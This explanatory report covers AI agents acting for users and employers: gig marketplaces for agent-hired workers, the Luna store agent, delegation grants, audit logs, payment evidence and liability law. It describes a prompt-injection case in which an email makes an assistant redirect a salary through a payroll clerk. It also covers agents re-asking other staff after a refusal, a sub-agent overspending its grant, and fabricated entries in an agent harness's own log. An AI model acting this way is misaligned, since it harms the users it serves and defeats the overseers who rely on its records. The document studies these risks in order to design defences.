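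The market was also smaller than Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads suggests. That figure probably counts places for workers, because the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, and a single listing can offer hundreds. Requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places.

Some listings were for help with fraud or deception, such as creating accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 51 abusive listings and one harmless one. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A fraudster could also reword a request to avoid the rules. The paper's six categories of abuse contain only 35 listings in total, so the true share is uncertain.

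Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). A hiring permission limited to people who could work in San Francisco would have blocked that attempt.

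In August, the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, although headlines attributed it to Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. That is a good reason to keep workplace rules outside the model, where workers and reviewers can read them.

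### Protecting the people who do the work

Software was managing workers long before Luna. In ride-hailing and logistics, it assigns tasks, sets performance targets and enforces rules of conduct. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks, and conclude that current systems often undermine workers' welfare. The research covers earlier software, not language-model agents, and a link doesn't prove that the software caused the harm. Still, an agent that does the same work could easily create the same pressures.

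The most immediate problem on RentAHuman is that workers may not get paid. One listing that Mehta and Deshkumar examined asked workers to follow an Instagram page. One of the researchers applied, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter who tried the site for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Escrow doesn't protect workers if a requester can collect their work before formally hiring them.

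Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that marketplaces disclose when the requester is an agent, warn workers about risky types of task, and stop requesters from closing a task without paying or formally rejecting the work. Andon Labs, the company behind Luna, went further by employing the shop's workers itself and guaranteeing their pay, according to Fortune. A marketplace is unlikely to do that for a single errand, but it could guarantee payment for the time a worker has already spent.

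Tomašev and colleagues also warn against micromanagement and suggest that agents sometimes assign work through a qualified human intermediary. Another danger they describe is the "moral crumple zone", where a person has little control over the outcome but takes the blame for it. If the assistant gives a courier the wrong order number, for example, the courier shouldn't be held responsible.

### When an employee becomes the confused deputy

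Ana's AI assistant can't read or change her employer's payroll file, but it can message the payroll clerk, who can do both. Suppose a malicious email causes the assistant to tell the clerk that Ana has changed banks and to give an attacker's account number as hers. The clerk enters the number, and Ana's next salary payment goes to the attacker.

Every software check succeeds because the assistant may message the clerk and the clerk may edit the file. As in Hardy's story, one party supplies the destination and another the permission. Tomašev and colleagues would protect against confused deputies by giving agents narrow, short-lived credentials, but that doesn't help here because the assistant has no payroll credential to narrow. The problem can also arise without an attacker, since an agent that is refused may ask a colleague with wider access.

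The clerk needs to see where the request came from. He or she would be more suspicious of a request from "Ana's assistant, after reading an email from outside the company" than of one from "Ana". As with an approval prompt, ordinary code should add the source to the request. Systems that track the sources of data, such as CaMeL, could supply it.

The payroll system should also check the assistant's grant as well as the clerk's. Requiring the assistant to have permission to edit the file would be too strict, because Ana can't edit it either, yet she may ask the clerk to correct her own record. Let P be the changes and disclosures the clerk may make, Q those that Ana may request, and G those that she has allowed the assistant to request for her. The clerk should act on the assistant's message only if the action is in P ∩ Q ∩ G:

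| The assistant's request | In P? | In Q? | In G? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send Ana her latest payslip | Yes | Yes | Yes | The clerk may send it |
| Pay her salary into a new account | Yes | Yes | No | The clerk asks Ana directly |
| Send her a colleague's payslip | Yes | No | No | The system refuses |

This check works only if the request arrives in a form that software can read. If the assistant calls the clerk or sends an ordinary email, the clerk has to apply the rule without help. Employers could require agents to use a request form for sensitive changes.

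Finally, the clerk must be free to refuse a doubtful request without penalty, and should have a person to consult. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a large difference in authority can stop junior staff from raising concerns, and how people carry out familiar types of instruction without much thought. A clerk who believes that the assistant speaks for a senior manager may keep quiet about concerns and comply without much thought.

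Even a careful person can't refuse to help with a harmful plan if they see only their own part of it. An agent could ask one worker to photograph a building, another to find out when it closes and a third to collect a key. Each request might look harmless, and Krook notes that the workers might not know they were helping to commit a crime. A marketplace or an employer could look for suspicious combinations in an agent's requests, although an agent that used several marketplaces would be harder to catch.

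A refusal also has to apply beyond the conversation in which it was given. Otherwise the assistant could send the same request to every clerk in the payroll office until someone agreed. The request system should record the first refusal and its reason, and show both to anyone who receives the request again.

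## Records, disputes and responsibility

In July, Ana finds a hotel charge on her card statement that she doesn't recognise. Every permission for the Lisbon trip has expired, so she has to rely on records to find out who made the booking and on what authority.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance on what to record: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data and operation involved, the outcome of the policy check, and the time. Software should write the record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it at the end of the task. When agents delegate, the record should also identify the grant the agent used and the grant above it. The log should include refusals too, because a series of refused attempts may be the only sign that someone hijacked an agent.

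### A log of Ana's hotel booking

A useful log of the booking might look like this:

| No. | Time | Who acted | Event | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Ana | Approves the trip for at most €900 | G1, the root grant | Granted |
| 2 | 09:20 | assistant-77, for Ana | Lets hotel-agent-12 book a room in Lisbon for at most €400 | G2, under G1 | Granted |
| 3 | 09:31 | hotel-agent-12, for Ana | Tries to book a room for €460 | G2 | Refused, over €400 |
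| 4 | 09:34 | hotel-agent-12, for Ana | Books a room for €310 | G2 | Allowed |

If the agents had used Ana's password, the travel site's log would contain only "09:34, ana-4821, room booked, €310". As with any shared login, the log wouldn't show who made the booking. It also wouldn't show the grant or its €400 limit. If Ana denied making the booking, the only evidence would point to her.

No single party sees all four events. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore propose that each party record its own part. Their IETF draft has four types of record:

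- **Interaction records** cover what the user and the agent told each other, including approvals and refusals.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, with what limits.
- **Action records** describe what happened at the service where an action took effect.
- **Authorisation transition records** show when permissions began, changed or ended.

All the records for one task share a trace identifier, and each refers to the event that led to it, so an investigator can put them in order. The travel site's action record describes the request that reached the site, so the investigator can check the agent's account against a record the agent didn't write.

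AgentCap links each permission to the decision behind it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that when logging is a separate step, a developer can forget it or record the wrong details. AgentCap's policy engine creates the decision and its record in the same branch of code, then puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it. An investigator who has the token can look up why the engine issued it. When the engine refuses a request, it records the exact reason and issues no token. The signature protects the identifier but not the record, which someone could still edit. The paper's list of details for each record also leaves out the recipient and the amount, both of which a payment dispute would need.

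### Making changes visible

A tamper-evident log reveals whether anyone has altered its entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, Ana's log becomes:

```
h1 = H(start, 1, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1,    2, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2,    3, entry 3)
h4 = H(h3,    4, entry 4)
```

Suppose the company that keeps the log wants to hide the refused €460 booking. If it deletes entry 3, the numbering has a gap and h4 no longer matches. But the company could then renumber entry 4 and recompute its hash, leaving a shorter log with no visible error.

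An outside party can prevent this by keeping a copy of h4, because any rewritten log would end in a different hash. The copy doesn't reveal the entries, so the outside party doesn't have to learn about Ana's trip. The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an outside copy, everyone still has to trust the operator.

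### What a tamper-evident log cannot prove

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. If the hotel agent makes a booking that its software never logs, every hash will still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system of this type, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own harness. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Keeping the log outside the harness therefore matters more than protecting its entries.

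*HANSARD* (2026) places a separate recorder on each of five channels: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. If an agent uses a channel that has no recorder, its actions there are never numbered and leave no gap.

Proving that an agent broke its limits is easier than proving that it never did. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated action and a complete list of grants can prove a violation. Ruling out violations requires independent records that would have revealed any that occurred.

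The recorded purpose may also be false. AgentCap, for example, records the purpose that the model declares, so a hijacked model can put a false one in the log. Ana's original request, recorded by software outside the model, is better evidence of what she wanted.

### Matching AP2's mandates and receipts

For payments, the AP2 protocol produces evidence that several companies hold. In a dispute, an investigator under AP2's rules:

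1. verifies the Checkout Mandate in the same way as the merchant did
2. recomputes the hash of the merchant's signed checkout
3. confirms that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of this Checkout Mandate
4. verifies the Payment Mandate, using the checkout hash to confirm that it belongs to this purchase
5. confirms that the payment receipt refers to the hash of this Payment Mandate.

If every step succeeds, the investigator knows which purchase the mandates covered and how the merchant and the payment company responded.

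The investigator still has to obtain the documents. Ana's bank may have the Payment Mandate, but the merchant or the assistant's operator has the Checkout Mandate, and either might be reluctant to hand it over. AP2's documentation suggests that an automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate would be useful, but version 0.2 doesn't provide one. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how they should resolve disputes.

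### The law on agents and unauthorised payments

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

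EU law has no equivalent provision. The E-Commerce Directive (2000) requires member states to allow electronic contracts but doesn't mention electronic agents, so national contract law determines whether an assistant's action binds its user.

Payment law asks a separate question, which is whether the customer authorised the payment. The main rules are in Regulation Z for US credit cards, Regulation E for US debit cards and bank transfers, and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), known as PSD2:

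| | US credit card | US debit card or transfer | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorised if | Another person had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer received no benefit | Another person had no actual authority, and the customer received no benefit | The customer did not consent in the agreed form |
| Usual limit on the customer's loss | $50 | $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that | €50, or nothing if she couldn't have noticed the theft |
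| Main exception | None for carelessness alone | Losses can exceed $500 if she leaves a charge on her statement unreported for 60 days | She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |

In both places, the burden of proof falls mainly on the bank or card issuer. Under PSD2, a record that someone used the card or account isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A log containing only Ana's name is therefore weak evidence for her bank as well as for her.

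Card networks have their own dispute rules, which let a customer's bank reverse a payment and recover the money from the merchant's bank. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that don't match their description. These rules can give a customer more protection than the law requires, but they concern the payment and the merchant, not how well an assistant followed instructions.

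### The agent bought the wrong thing within its limits

Suppose Ana wanted to stay near the conference, but the €310 room is an hour away and non-refundable. The payment records show a valid grant, a price below €400 and a room in Lisbon. The travel site and the bank acted correctly.

The interaction and delegation records can show where a request went wrong. If Ana asked for a room near the conference and the assistant left that out of its instructions to the hotel agent, the assistant made the mistake. If the instruction reached the hotel agent, the mistake was the hotel agent's. If Ana never mentioned the location, neither agent disobeyed her. Kühlewind and Birkholz give a similar example, in which a user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the request, and the user receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which company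 to ask for a refund.

Ana will probably have to pay the hotel. The US act lets people cancel some transactions if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that provision doesn't cover a mistake by their own agent. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, but it would be hard to use against a hotel that had no reason to suspect an error. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but the Consumer Rights Directive (2011) excludes hotel rooms booked for specific dates and most passenger transport.

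Payment law doesn't help Ana much either, because she authorised a purchase of this kind. PSD2 allows refunds of some authorised card payments if the customer didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. That could help someone who gave an agent open-ended permission, but Ana agreed to €400 and the room cost less. Visa's dispute category for services that don't match their description wouldn't apply if the hotel described the room accurately.

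That leaves a claim against the company that runs the assistant, which would depend on that company's terms of service and on general contract and consumer law. No EU-wide law or federal US statute specifies when an operator must pay for an agent's poor choice. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, but not to purely financial losses such as money spent on a badly chosen room.

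### A sub-agent exceeded its grant

Suppose the travel site accepts the €460 booking instead of refusing it. The records settle most of the resulting dispute. They show that G2 allowed €400, that the hotel agent's signed request was for €460, and that no other grant covered the difference. They also show that the travel site received the limit and failed to enforce it.

Who pays is less certain. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives her card to someone, such as a relative or colleague, is fully liable even if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to Ana's agent. But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the bank would have to treat the agent's operator as the person Ana trusted. Ana could also argue that she never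 handed over her card, only permission to spend up to €400. The regulation doesn't address either argument, and courts haven't settled the question.

Ana's position is better with a US credit card. Apparent authority depends on what the customer led others to believe, and a merchant that received a signed limit of €400 can't easily claim it believed the agent could spend €460. However, neither US definition of an unauthorised payment covers one that benefits the customer. Ana should dispute the booking before the trip, because staying in the room would weaken her claim.

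Under PSD2, Ana could argue that she never consented to a €460 payment. If the bank accepts this, it normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, and it can try to recover the money from whoever failed to check the limit. But under the directive, consent has to be given in the form Ana and her bank agreed on. If the limit was only in a token at the travel site, the bank could respond that she had consented to payments from that site and never told the bank about a limit. An AP2 mandate would strengthen her case, because her wallet service receives the limit before releasing the payment.

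### Someone used a stolen token

If a token works for anyone who holds it, a record of its use doesn't prove who used it. A thief could copy the hotel agent's token from a badly protected log and book a €390 room under another name, and the travel site would record the booking as the hotel agent's. The guest's name and the network address may suggest theft.

With a sender-constrained token, a valid signature means that the request came from either the agent's software or someone with access to its key. The operator's log might help to decide between them, but a missing entry proves little because the operator controls the log. If an independent recorder on the agent's outgoing connections had no record of the request, that would be better evidence that it came from elsewhere.

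Existing law handles this dispute best. The thief had no authority and Ana received no benefit, so she would usually lose at most $50 or €50, and often nothing. In the United States, she should report the theft quickly if the token was linked to a debit card.

Ana would be in a weaker position if she gave the agent her password. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and a bank might argue that giving them to an AI agent was gross negligence. The outcome would depend on the circumstances, and the directive was written before such agents existed. Records showing that Ana used a narrow token would help her rebut the bank's argument.

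A prompt injection attack is harder to classify than a theft. If an email causes the assistant to pay an attacker, the assistant uses its own key and Ana's valid grant. Regulation E's commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief obtains the customer's card or access code through fraud and then uses it, but here the attacker obtained neither. Ana could argue that the attacker made the payment, and her bank could argue that she authorised the software that made it. Neither Regulation E nor PSD2 settles who has to pay, even if a record shows that the account number came from a stranger's email.

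### The IETF's AUDIT session

Companies can combine their records only if they agree on a format. At its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the IETF held a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Engineers use these sessions to discuss whether a problem is ready for a working group. An earlier session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), was declined in July.

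The IETF agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, and three uses: helping individual users, tracking agents that set up cloud services for companies, and auditing spoken and written conversations. The longest item was a 30-minute discussion of what a working group should cover. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders.

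Even as a finished standard, the draft would not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of companies that all agree to falsify their records. It also isn't meant to stop a bad action as it happens.

### The privacy cost of detailed chains

The records that help Ana in a dispute also contain details about her life. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but warns that the agents' records can reveal what a person was trying to do, such as get to a job interview without their employer finding out.

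A trace identifier makes this worse by connecting records at different companies. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, a service can learn from the information passed along with a request roughly how large the task is, how its parts fit together and who took part earlier. They suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless reference when a request leaves an organisation. The hotel would then see "ref 81c4" instead of Ana's name and her assistant's, and only the assistant's operator could look up what the reference stands for. In a dispute, however, the hotel would depend on that operator to produce the missing records.

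They also suggest registering only a hash of a conversation in a shared log and keeping the text elsewhere, though the hash still reveals when the interaction took place.

aiAuthZ offers a way to delete old data while keeping a log that nobody may alter. Its hashes cover a fingerprint of each entry's private content, not the content itself. After a set period, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the fingerprint and the decision, so the chain of hashes still matches. Ana's travel details would be gone, but the log would still prove that the site refused a booking at 09:31. As with AP2's checkout hashes, the fingerprints need some unpredictable data mixed in, or someone could guess short content such as a hotel's name.

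### Signatures that have to last for years

An access token has to resist forgery only until it expires, which may be within minutes, but a mandate has to remain convincing evidence for as long as someone might dispute the purchase. PSD2 generally gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and contract claims can arise years later.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. AgentCap signs its tokens with the Ed25519 algorithm, and AP2's documentation gives ECDSA as an example of an algorithm for signing checkouts. Neither is one of those standards, but the companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement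 whether the weaknesses affect either one.

If a signature method failed in 2030, a forger could create a mandate that Ana had supposedly signed in 2027. Ana could also disown a mandate she had signed, because the signature would no longer prove that she signed it. The remedy is to obtain dated proof of the document's existence before the signature method fails. *Evidence Record Syntax*, an IETF standard from 2007, provides this proof through timestamps that an archive renews with stronger methods before the old ones fail. A copy of a log's latest hash, kept outside the log, can also show that the log's entries existed by the copy's date, as long as that date is reliable and the hash function remains secure.

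Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Replacing signing keys does not protect mandates already signed, so whoever stores those mandates will have to timestamp them again before the old signatures become unreliable.
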